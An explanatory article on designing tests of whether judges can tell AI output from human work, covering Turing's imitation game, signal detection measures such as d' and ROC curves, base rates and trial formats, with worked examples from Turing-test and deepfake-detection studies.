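# Testing whether experts can tell AI output from human work: how to specify indistinguishability milestones for forecasts and evaluations

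## What an indistinguishability milestone is

An indistinguishability milestone is a stated point in AI progress, reached when judges cannot tell AI output from human output. Two examples come from surveys of AI researchers run by the research group AI Impacts. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks, 39 in all. One task is to read a written passage aloud so well that the recording "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener". Another is to produce a song "indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", such as "a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift".

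Some other tasks on the same list can be judged from published results, such as the US Top 40 chart or the results of the Putnam mathematics competition. No institution publishes a list of AI recordings that expert listeners failed to tell from a voice actor's, so somebody has to run a test and decide the many details that the milestone's wording leaves open.

To test whether experts can tell an AI voice from a voice actor, we need to specify which experts, because a casting director, a sound engineer and a researcher who builds detectors for synthetic speech listen for different things. We also need to decide whether the AI fails if only one expert in ten can tell. The actor could be a star or a jobbing audiobook narrator, and may or may not read the same passage as the AI. The test also depends on how many clips each expert hears, how long they are and who picks them. Finally, we need to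 set the score below which an expert counts as unable to tell. A listener who is right 55 times in 100 is doing slightly better than a coin flip, but few people would describe that listener as able to tell.

Grace and colleagues use "experienced listeners" in the full wording of the song task but "expert listeners" in its short label. A fan who knows every Taylor Swift album is experienced but may have no training in music or audio. That fan would also recognise any released track, so a fair test needs a real Swift song that the fan has never heard, and such songs are hard to obtain.

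### Turing's imitation game

The best-known test of this kind comes from Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator in a separate room puts questions to a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which from their typed answers. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which gives the game its familiar form, with a machine and a human both presenting themselves as human.

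Turing's criterion therefore compares two error rates. Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, argues against some readers that the man-woman game matters, because it sets the score the machine has to match. Suppose interrogators choose wrongly in 40 of every 100 games between a man and a woman. A machine meets the criterion if they also choose wrongly in 40 of every 100 games against it, even though they are right in the other 60.

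The often-quoted 70% figure comes from a different passage of the paper, where Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an "average interrogator" would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also distinguishes the empirical question of whether computers have reached the 70% level from the conceptual question of whether a computer that reached it would have a mind.

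Turing did not set a duration or number of games for the test itself. Scholars still disagree about how to score it, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Some take the 70% as the pass mark, some want the machine to convince the interrogator more often than chance, and some compare the machine's results with those of the man-woman game. In Shieber (2004), the machine passes if the interrogator can do no better than random guessing over many games. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, also treats 50% as true indistinguishability, and suspects that Turing chose 70% as a reasonable goal for a task that looked hard enough at the time.

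The same result can be a pass under one of these readings and a fail under another. In a hypothetical test, interrogators correctly identify the machine in 62 of 100 games. The machine passes if the threshold is at most 70% correct identifications. It fails on Shieber's reading, because someone who guessed every time would have only about a 1% chance of getting 62 or more right. On the man-woman reading, the outcome depends on how often the man deceived interrogators. They were wrong 38 times against the machine, so it passes if he deceived them 35 times and fails if he deceived them 45 times.

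Turing revised the game in January 1952, in the BBC radio discussion *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version, a jury questions a single hidden player. A machine must fool "a considerable proportion" of the jury, whose members "should not be expert about machines", according to the script as quoted by Kabbach. Turing now expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot writes in *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* (IEEE Spectrum). In 1950 he had predicted fifty years for a much easier test.

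The survey milestones call for an expert judge, whereas Turing wanted laypeople. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, finds two reasons for Turing's choice. People who can explain and predict what a machine does are little tempted to see intelligence in it, so experts would tend to explain away a success. And if ordinary people were the judges, a pass would mark a change in how the public saw machines. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) notes that the choice also made the test somewhat easier for the machine. The two requirements conflict less than they seem to, because Turing excluded people who know about machines, while the survey asks for people who know about voices or songs. For example, a casting director with no interest in software would satisfy both.

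### Judges, comparisons and trials

The *judge* is the person or software that decides whether an item or conversation partner is human or AI. The *human comparison* is the human-made sample or human participant that the judge compares the AI with, such as the voice actor's recording or the woman in Turing's first game. A *trial* is one decision by one judge. *Chance performance* is the score a judge would get by guessing.

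Trials come in two main formats. In the *yes/no format*, the judge sees one item and says whether it is AI or human, as the jury did in Turing's 1952 version of the test. In *paired choice*, the judge sees one AI item and one human item and says which is which, as in Turing's 1950 imitation game. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) calls a conversational test "viva voce" if the judge has one hidden partner and "parallel-paired" if there are two.

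The format matters because judges can default to one answer. Turing worried that jurors facing one hidden player would answer "It must be a machine" every time without proper thought, so he wanted each jury to judge many times and sometimes to face a real man. A juror who always answers "machine" scores 100% if every player is a machine, but only 50% if half the players are human. Paired choice largely removes this problem because the judge has to call one item human and the other AI. A judge who mistakes the AI for a human therefore also mistakes the human for an AI, so judges who perform at chance take half of the humans in the test for machines.

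Shieber observes that a single trial can't show whether a judge can tell AI from human, because a blind guess is right half the time. Even twenty trials may be too few. Wellyanto et al. had friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chat with that researcher and with a chatbot built from ten years of private messages to imitate that researcher. The judges picked out the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. Guessing would produce a result at least that far from an even split about a quarter of the time.

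Judges can also score below chance. If they mistake the AI for the human in 80 of 100 pairs, they can tell the two apart quite reliably but are mislabelling them. Kabbach therefore counts a machine that regularly seems more normal than real people as failing an indistinguishability test.

A judge may score at chance either because the AI and human outputs do not differ or because they do differ and the judge misses it. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these two causes in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected short answers to questions about stories, some from people and some from the language model GPT-5, and showed them to judges in pairs. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation told the two sources apart with about 92% accuracy, so the answers did differ. Human judges did better than chance, though not by a wide margin,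 and GPT-5, also used as a judge, did far better than the humans. A claim that AI output is indistinguishable from human work is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the judge.

### Forecasts and evaluations

People use indistinguishability milestones in evaluations and forecasts. An evaluation measures how well a particular group of judges can tell a particular set of AI outputs from human work, and the evaluator can report the result as a number with its uncertainty. A forecasting question has to resolve as yes or no by a set date, even if the result is borderline, two studies disagree or nobody has run a test.

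*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports both a measurement and a verdict. Judges played 36 games in Finnish and could answer "undecided". Their final answers were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The measurement is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of games. This gives 1/36, or about 0.03, where guessing would give about zero. The verdict was a pass, under a rule the researchers had registered beforehand. The same games could also be scored by accuracy, which was 47% with the undecided games included and 52% without them.

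In their survey, Grace and colleagues asked when each task would be "feasible", which they defined to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could manage it in under a year if it chose to. AI can therefore reach a milestone before anyone has built the system, when there is no recording to play to an expert listener. If today's best system fails a test, that is good evidence, but not proof, that AI has not reached the milestone.

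### The parts of a full specification

A milestone has six parts if different people could test it and agree on whether it has been met. The table compares the voice-actor milestone and Turing's game on each part.

| Part | What it has to fix | Voice-actor milestone | Turing's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | The quantity that the test yields, such as the share of pairs that judges label correctly | None | How often the interrogator decides wrongly |
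| Materials | The AI items, the human comparison, their length and who selects them | "A written passage" and "a voice actor" | Typed conversation on almost any subject |
| Sample size | The number of judges, items and trials | None | Many games, number open |
| Judges | Who qualifies, and whether one judge or the whole group decides | "An expert listener" | An "average interrogator"; in 1952, a jury without experts on machines |
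| Freedom to probe | What judges may ask, replay or inspect, and for how long | None | Any question, with no time limit in the criterion |
| Rule for the verdict | The result that counts as "cannot tell" | "Can't be distinguished" | Wrong as often as in the man-woman game (1950); a "considerable proportion" of the jury deceived (1952) |

A listener can probe a recording by replaying it, slowing it down or looking at a plot of its frequencies, even though a clip can't answer questions. A test could also let the listener ask for the same line again in an angrier voice. In 1952 Turing let the judge ask "anything" and the machine use "all sorts of tricks", which according to IEEE Spectrum left it free to pose as a foreigner with a limited grasp of the local culture.

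The rule for the verdict needs a number to turn the measure into a yes or a no. "Judges label no more than 55% of pairs correctly" has a number but is incomplete, because the 55% could apply either to the judges' score in the test or to the score they would get over a very long run of trials. These two scores can be far apart in a test with 20 trials. A judge whose long-run score is 65% will get 11 or fewer right, and so pass the AI, in roughly one test out of four.

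## How to measure whether judges can tell: accuracy, fooling rate and d-prime

A 55% threshold needs to specify what is being measured, because common measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same set of answers, as they did in a Turing test of the language model GPT-4. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each judge chat for five minutes with one hidden partner and then say whether the partner was human or AI. Judges said GPT-4 was human in 54% of games and real people were human in 67%.

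The *fooling rate* is the share of AI items, or in this test AI partners, that judges take for human. Jones and Bergen set the pass mark at 50%, reasoning that judges at that rate are doing no better than chance. They concluded that GPT-4 had passed because its 54% did not differ significantly from 50%. But judges called 67% of real people human, significantly more than the share for GPT-4. Judges who could not tell the two apart would have called both human equally often, whether or not that rate was 50%. In the yes/no format, chance performance therefore means a fooling rate equal to the share of real people that judges call human, which GPT-4 did not reach.

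### Why a test needs both kinds of item

Two numbers describe the answers in a yes/no test. The *hit rate* is the share of AI items that judges correctly call AI, which was 46% for GPT-4. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of human items that judges wrongly call AI, which was 33%, so judges correctly called the other 67% human. If a test has equal numbers of AI and human items, accuracy is the average of the percentages judged correctly in each group. For GPT-4, the average of 46% and 67% gives an accuracy of 56.5%.

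A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of AI-made portraits but also misclassified 68.2% of real photographs as AI-made.

Wixted (2026) writes in *Signal Detection Theory* that researchers still surprisingly often compute accuracy from tests with only one kind of item. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) used such a test as the simpler of two designs in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*. Participants had to decide whether their partner was a human or an AI, but the partner was always an AI. This design gives a fooling rate but no false-alarm rate, so it cannot distinguish judges who can identify an AI from those who answer "machine" every time, a habit that worried Turing.

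### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory separates judges' ability to tell two kinds of item apart from their tendency to favour one answer. It grew out of 1950s engineering work on signals in noisy channels, and psychologists then used it to study hearing and vision. The classic text is Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), and a standard modern one is *Detection Theory* by Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman. The formulas below follow Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999).

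The theory treats a listener's impression of how artificial a clip sounds as a single number, the strength of the evidence that the clip is AI. This number varies with the clip and with the listener's attention. AI clips produce higher numbers on average than human clips, but the two sets of numbers overlap, and the theory assumes that each follows a bell curve. The listener chooses a cut-off, called the *criterion*, and answers "AI" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

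In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the two curves have averages of 0 and 2, and each has a standard deviation of 1. If we apply this to clips, human clips average 0 and AI clips average 2. With the criterion at 0.5, the listener labels 93% of AI clips as AI (the hit rate) and 31% of human clips as AI (the false-alarm rate). A more cautious listener might set the criterion at 1.5, which would lower the hit rate to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 7%, although both listeners hear the same difference between the clips.

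*D-prime*, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so it is 2 for both listeners. In practice nobody can observe the curves, but the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are enough to work out the distance:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets have this function built in. A d' of zero means the judge cannot tell the two kinds of item apart.

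The measure of response bias is c, the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

When AI output is the signal, a positive c means that the judge leans towards answering "human", and a negative c means that the judge leans towards "AI". Definitions of c vary, so they need checking before studies are compared. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* measures c from the mean of the no-signal curve instead of the midpoint between the two curves. For 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in 60, Landy's c is 0.385, while the formula above gives −0.20.

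For GPT-4, z(0.46) is −0.10 and z(0.33) is −0.44, so d' is 0.34 and c is 0.27. Judges leaned towards answering "human", which pushed the fooling rate above half, but they could still tell GPT-4 from people to a modest degree. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the test could detect an obvious machine.

Two related studies used the same question. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) ran a public online version. The published version of the 2024 paper (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) added a replication in which undergraduates judged the later model GPT-4o. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

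| System and study | AI taken for human | Real people taken for human | Mean of the two correct rates | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, 2024 | 22% | 67% | 72.5% | 1.21 |
| GPT-3.5, 2024 | 50% | 67% | 58.5% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4, best prompt, 2023 | 49.7% | 66% | 58% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 54% | 67% | 56.5% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 77% | 71% | 47% | −0.19 |

The portrait test shows how much bias can change the raw rates. Llama 4 Maverick, whose bias ran in the opposite direction to Claude Opus 4.8's, accepted 98.5% of real photographs as real but caught only about 18% of AI portraits, a figure implied by its reported bias. The two models' hit rates differ by 78 percentage points, yet d' is about 1.3 for both. Human observers, who had almost no bias, reached about 2.1.

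A few answers can change d' greatly when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. If Llama's false-alarm rate were 3% instead of 1.5%, its d' would be 1.0. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait in the same test, which gives a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The most common correction, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, changes only the extreme rates: with n trials, a rate of 0 becomes 0.5/n and a rate of 1 becomes (n − 0.5)/n. The loglinear correction instead adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. Either way, a score of 25 out of 25 becomes 98%. If many judges reach such extremes, Wixted blames the procedure. The task may be much too easy, it may induce an extreme bias, or each judge may have too few trials.

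Incentives also shift the criterion. Landy derives the best criterion for a judge who knows what each answer is worth. When AI and human items are equally common, it is c = ln(G_human / G_AI) / d', where G is what the judge gains by being right about each kind of item. If being right about a human item counts double, a judge with a d' of 0.34 should set c at about 2.0 and call only 3% of AI items AI. The fooling rate would then be 97%, though the judge's d' is the same as in the GPT-4 test. Real people usually move their criterion less than would be optimal, but the weaker the evidence, the more a small asymmetry in rewards or instructions can change the fooling rate.

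### Converting between yes/no and paired choice

An unbiased judge in the yes/no format puts the criterion halfway between the two averages, d'/2 from each. The judge is then right with probability Φ(d'/2), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

In paired choice, the judge compares two impressions and calls the stronger one AI. The difference between the impressions averages d'. Each impression has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2, and the judge is right with probability Φ(d'/√2). Paired choice is therefore easier than judging one item at a time, for the same judge and the same items.

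| d' | Accuracy in yes/no, unbiased judge | Accuracy in paired choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |

What an accuracy threshold means therefore depends on the test format. For example, a milestone might require that judges be right at most 70% of the time, the figure in Turing's prediction. Judges with a d' of 0.9 would score 67% in the yes/no format, so the AI would pass, but 74% in paired choice, so it would fail.

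The conversion assumes that judges do not prefer one position in the pair, but some do. In the paired test by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 as a judge strongly preferred whichever answer came first. Showing every pair in both orders, as that study did, stops such a preference from favouring the AI or the human, but the preference still lowers the judge's accuracy.

The wording of the question mattered too. Human judges who compared GPT-5's answers with human ones reached a d' of 0.77 when asked to pick out the AI and only 0.27 when asked to pick out the human. The two tasks are logically identical, because identifying the source of one answer also identifies the source of the other.

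Those values are not directly comparable with d' values from yes/no tests. Zhao and colleagues used a paired task and calculated d' as z(H) − z(F) without dividing by √2, which makes it larger by that factor. A d' of 0.77 calculated this way is roughly 0.54 on the yes/no scale. Anyone setting a d' threshold therefore also needs to specify the test format.

### When the two curves differ in width

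The formula for d' assumes that both bell curves have the same standard deviation. This assumption can easily fail when one model produces all the AI items and many people produce the human ones, because the human items may vary much more.

Suppose the evidence that a clip is AI-made has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for human clips, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for AI clips. A judge with the criterion at 0.5 has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, so d' is 1.5. If the same judge hears the same clips equally well but moves the criterion to 1.5, the rates become 16% and 7%, and d' drops to 0.5.

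An analyst can't detect the problem from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend collecting graded answers, such as "surely human", "probably human", "probably AI" and "surely AI". The analyst can then place a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring answers and calculate both rates at each cut-off. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve. The area under it is 0.5 for a judge who cannot tell AI output from human work and 1 for a perfect judge.

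The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen AI item gets a more AI-like rating than a randomly chosen human item, with ties counting half. Suppose a judge gives the four answers above to 40, 30, 20 and 10% of human clips, and to 20, 30, 30 and 20% of AI clips. The AI clip gets the higher rating in 51% of possible pairs and ties in 25%, so the area is 0.51 + 0.25/2 = 0.635. Landy shows that, under the theory, this area equals the accuracy the judge would reach in paired choice. For the clips with unequal spreads, it is 0.81 wherever the judge puts the criterion.

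Evaluators can convert the area under the ROC curve back into a d' by multiplying z of the area by √2. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this method to measure how well language models recognise AI-written texts. It also varies the order of the answer options and what the models are told about the share of AI texts, both of which should shift the bias without changing d'. Jones and Bergen asked their judges for a confidence rating with each verdict, so a Turing test like theirs needs no extra questions for an ROC analysis.

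### Scores below chance

In the table of Turing tests, GPT-4o has a negative d', because judges called it human slightly more often than they called people human. The reversal was much larger in a test where judges talked to a human and an AI at once. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a persona. Judges were therefore right in 27% of pairs, which gives a d' of √2 × z(0.27), or about −0.87.

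Stanislaw and Todorov attribute a negative d' to either sampling error or judges who mix up the answers, saying "yes" when they mean "no". Sampling error is a poor explanation for a split of 73 to 27, because even with only 100 pairs, guessing would produce a split that uneven less than once in 100,000 attempts.

Another cause is that judges notice a real difference and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Zhao and colleagues found this when they used GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4's own answers were longer than people's, and it tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI answer or the human one. Its d' was 0.79 when it was looking for the AI answer and −1.11 when it was looking for the human one.

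People make similar mistakes. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people judged AI-made faces to be real more often than real faces, and AI poems to be human more often than poems by famous poets. It also cites work by Jakesch and colleagues in which readers of self-descriptions took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although a language model can easily produce both.

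There are two ways to read a result like GPT-4.5's. One is that the machine passes comfortably, because the judges were asked to identify the human and did worse than chance. Kabbach's reading is that the machine fails a test of indistinguishability, because anyone who reversed every verdict would be right 73% of the time.

Rahimov and colleagues object to such results altogether. They argue that, by the logic of the Turing test, a machine should never outperform humans, so if judges identify it less than half the time, the experiment was not done correctly. They made this objection to GPT-4's 54% fooling rate, but it does not hold there. Judges identified GPT-4 in 46% of its games and recognised real people in 67% of theirs, so their overall accuracy was above chance. In a test with one partner at a time, a fooling rate above 50% may reflect only a tendency to answer "human".

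The objection is stronger for paired choice. A judge who made the best use of the evidence could not stay below 50% in the long run, because reversing the answers would give a higher score. A score well below 50% therefore shows that the judges had mistaken ideas about how humans or machines behave. It may also mean that the human participants made little effort or that the instructions confused people, and the organisers should check for both. The judges' mistaken ideas need not be a fault in the test, but they make the pass fragile, because judges who learned the right answer after each round might soon correct themselves.

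If the question is whether a machine can pass itself off as a person, 73% clearly shows that it can. If the milestone is that listeners "can't distinguish" the AI from a human, then taken literally it requires a score close to 50%, whether slightly above or slightly below. GPT-4.5 passes a threshold of "at most 55% correct" but fails one of "between 45% and 55% correct".

### Choosing a pass mark

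The fooling rate is the easiest figure to explain and to misread, because it varies with a judge's bias even when d' stays the same. A judge with a d' of 1 and no bias would mistake 31% of AI items for human work. With a strong bias towards answering "human" (a c of 2), that would rise to 93%.

A fixed fooling rate is also a poor target for a forecast that runs over several years. Jones and Bergen expect people to mistake humans for AI more often as their opinion of AI rises. If judges came to call only 45% of real people human, a perfect imitator would fool them 45% of the time and miss a 50% pass mark that a weaker system met in 2024. Comparing the fooling rate with the share of real people judged human in the same test solves this problem.

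Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, average the rates at which judges correctly identify human items and AI items, and call the result *imitation detectability*. This measure accounts for false alarms and does not depend on how many items of each kind the test contains. It was 0.57 for image captions, 0.53 for word associations and 0.57 for conversations. For captions, judges recognised 67% of human items and 46% of AI items, the same rates as in the GPT-4 test.

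Zhang and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0.5 for a good imitator to 1 for a poor one, but scores can fall below 0.5. In their data, judges called the chatbot Blenderbot human 67% of the time when it talked to another AI, and called people human 64% of the time when those people talked to each other. This gives a score of about 0.49.

Strong bias also pulls imitation detectability towards 0.5, so biased judges make the AI look better than it is. With a d' of 1, the mean of the correct rates is 69% for an unbiased judge, 62% when c is 1 and 53% when c is 2. In the portrait test, the mean is 64% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58% for Llama 4 Maverick, despite their nearly equal d'. With a pass mark of 60%, whether the AI passed would depend on which of the two models was the judge.

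Speech researchers often use a *mean opinion score* instead, which is the average of listeners' ratings of how natural or how good each clip sounds, typically from 1 to 5. Listeners don't have to decide whether a clip is AI, and they might still be able to tell even if the AI and human averages are equal. Suppose half the human recordings get a 5 and half get a 3, while every AI recording gets a 4. Both averages are 4, yet anyone who knew the pattern could identify every clip from its rating. An ROC area based on these ratings would be exactly 0.5, so it wouldn't reveal the difference either. A high opinion score is evidence that a voice is pleasant or natural, but a milestone about telling AI from human needs a test in which judges make that decision.

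D-prime handles bias better than the other measures, provided its assumptions roughly hold, but few readers find its units intuitive, so converting it to paired-choice accuracy helps. GPT-4's d-prime of 0.34 corresponds to about 59% accuracy, and a limit of 55% accuracy corresponds to a d-prime of 0.18.

The judges' bias is also worth reporting for some purposes, such as when a false accusation could harm someone. Two groups of judges may have the same d' even though one mistakes far more real people for machines.

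Pooling the answers of several judges can also hide a skilled one. If nine of ten judges guess without bias and the tenth has a d' of 2, their combined answers give a hit rate of 53% and a false-alarm rate of 47%. The pooled d' is 0.17, just inside the 55% limit, even though the tenth judge would pick out the AI output in 92% of pairs.

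## What judges are shown and told: base rates, pairing and choice of samples

If 5% of the items in a test are AI-made, a judge who answers "human" every time is right 95% of the time, although their d' is zero. An accuracy score therefore means little without the *base rate*, the share of items that are AI-made.

The base rate also determines how far anyone should trust an accusation. Take a judge with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Among 1,000 items of which 500 are AI, the judge calls 400 AI items and 50 human items AI, so 89% of these accusations are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 items are AI, the judge catches 8 of them but also calls 99 human items AI, so only 7.5% of the accusations are right. With a base rate of p, a hit rate of H and a false-alarm rate of F, the share of accusations that are right is:

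pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

### How judges respond when AI items are rare

This calculation assumes that judges keep the same hit rate and false-alarm rate when AI items become rare, but people don't. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva tested this in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* using deepfakes, videos in which AI has swapped or altered a face. Half the videos were fake for one group of judges and a fifth were fake for another, with about 180 people in each group. Judges learned after each video whether they had been right, so they could notice how common the fakes were. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported rates.

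| Share of fakes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Accuracy | Accusations that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 | 73% | 72% |
| 20% | 55% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 | 78% | 46% |

The small fall in d' was not statistically significant. Judges mainly moved their criterion towards "real", and the fooling rate rose from 27% to 45%. Accuracy rose too, because there were more real videos to get right, but it stayed below the 80% that someone would score by answering "real" every time.

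A judge who wants to be right as often as possible should set the criterion c at ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'. With a fifth of the videos fake and a d' of 1.19, the best c is about 1.2, and a judge using it would miss more than 70% of the fakes. The judges in the experiment moved less than halfway to that point. In a test with few AI items, a high fooling rate may therefore reflect a sensible response to the base rate.

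Telling judges the base rate does not remove their bias towards answering "human". Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, told participants that half the videos were deepfakes. The paid participants still called 57% of them real and 38% fake, and were undecided about the rest. They also became slightly more likely to answer "fake" with each video they saw, while their overall accuracy did not change. Putting all the AI items late in such a test would therefore inflate the hit rate, so each judge needs a random order. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), more than 3,000 people judged media that was half AI-made, and participants in every country also thought that most of the items came from humans.

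Uneven base rates also occur in Turing tests. *Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, reports that undergraduates who questioned one hidden partner were right in 64% of 616 games. The partner was an AI in 395 of those games, also 64%, so answering "AI" every time would have been just as accurate. The undergraduates did have some skill, because they correctly identified 60% of the AI partners and 71% of the humans, which gives a d' of about 0.8.

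### Judges who do not know they are being tested

In most experiments, the judges know that some items are AI-generated and look for them. The markers in a University of Reading experiment knew nothing about the study. In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented students (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The scripts made up about 5% of the submissions in five psychology modules. The markers flagged 4 of the 63 (6%) for some form of poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in only 2 of those cases.

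The researchers had made little effort to hide the source. They used one standard prompt for each type of exam, discarded no answers and made almost no edits beyond deleting reference lists and formatting the essays. ChatGPT was in the news daily, the markers had guidance to watch for answers that seemed "too good to be true", and some of them ran suspicious answers through AI detectors.

The markers missed 94% of the AI scripts, but the study does not report their false-alarm rate, which is the share of the 1,134 real scripts they flagged. If they flagged 6% of the real scripts, their d' was zero. If they flagged 0.5%, or about six scripts, their d' was about 1, and they could have picked out the AI script in roughly three pairs out of four. A marker whose task is to grade, and whose flag may start a misconduct case, has good reason not to flag a script unless the evidence is strong. Scarfe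 and colleagues also think it very likely that some of the real students had used AI, which makes the human comparison uncertain.

The study shows that GPT-4 scripts could get through that exam system in 2023, but not whether the markers could have identified them if asked.

Other experiments compare warned and unwarned viewers directly. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people who watched one deepfake among four authentic videos without a warning were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only authentic videos. A second group knew that at least one of the videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of them picked out just the deepfake, and nearly half accused more than one video. Among the rest, roughly two in five were right, where guessing would give one in five. The warning therefore seems to have brought out some real ability to detect the deepfake,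 along with many false alarms.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies, includes one on conversational text with a similar result. Judges who had advance notice did better than chance, while those without it were 52% accurate.

Telling judges that some items are AI-generated is different from telling them how to spot those items. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), participants who had read about typical flaws, such as irregular shadows and speech glitches, detected deepfakes no more accurately than those who had not, though they seemed more confident.

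Researchers who don't want to alert their judges can ask an open question afterwards to find out what they noticed. In *Using deepfakes for experiments in the social sciences*, students watched a lecture by a deepfaked instructor and then described what they thought the study was about. None of them suspected manipulation, and they rated the deepfake as more authentic than the original video. An open question can miss a viewer who noticed something odd but did not think it worth mentioning.

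Another way is to ask judges for a verdict only after they have watched. Participants in *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) watched two videos, learned about deepfakes and then judged whether each video was one. About half of the 4,032 viewings were of deepfakes, and participants took 1,429 of those for real, a fooling rate of about 72%. This method works only once per judge, because judges afterwards expect deepfakes.

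Studies that don't warn judges about AI samples also tend to lose their most perceptive judges. In the second experiment of *AI Hyperrealism*, the researchers excluded 44 people who had realised that some faces might be AI-made, and kept 610. That exclusion makes sense when studying how people react to faces they believe are real, but in a test of whether people can tell AI faces from real ones, it would remove the people who can.

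The survey milestones use the words "can't be distinguished", which describe an ability, so they call for judges who know what they are looking for. A milestone about fraud or cheating might instead use the words "do not notice", which would call for judges who have not been warned.

### Trial formats

Besides single items and pairs, food scientists and others who run sensory tests use two formats that would also suit AI output. In a *same-different test*, the judge gets two items and says whether they come from the same kind of source. In a *triangle test*, the judge gets three items, two from one kind of source and one from the other, and picks the odd one out. The table shows how often an unbiased judge with a d' of 1 would be right in each format, if AI and human items are equally common and vary equally.

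| Format | The judge's task | Score from guessing | Score with a d' of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single item | Say whether it is AI or human | 50% | 69% |
| Pair | Say which item is AI | 50% | 76% |
| Same-different | Say whether both items have the same kind of source | 50% | 57% |
| Triangle | Pick the odd one out | 33% | 42% |

A judge with mistaken ideas about AI can score far below chance on single items and pairs, as happened with GPT-4.5. Same-different and triangle tests prevent this because the judge only has to notice a difference, not say which item came from the AI. But scores on these tests stay close to chance even when the difference is real, so they need many more trials. With a limit of 60% correct, this AI would fail on single items and pairs but pass on same-different and triangle tests.

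Pairing removes two other errors, according to *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games. A judge with two partners can compare the AI with a real person instead of a mental picture of one. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two is human, and so doesn't have to guess the base rate.

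It is less clear how much the comparison itself helps. Judges who met one partner at a time told the old chatbot ELIZA from humans with a d' of 1.21, which should give 80% accuracy in pairs. In the three-party games, judges were right about ELIZA 77% of the time. This is only a rough check because the two studies used different judges, but it gives no sign that having a human partner on the same screen helped judges more than the theory predicts.

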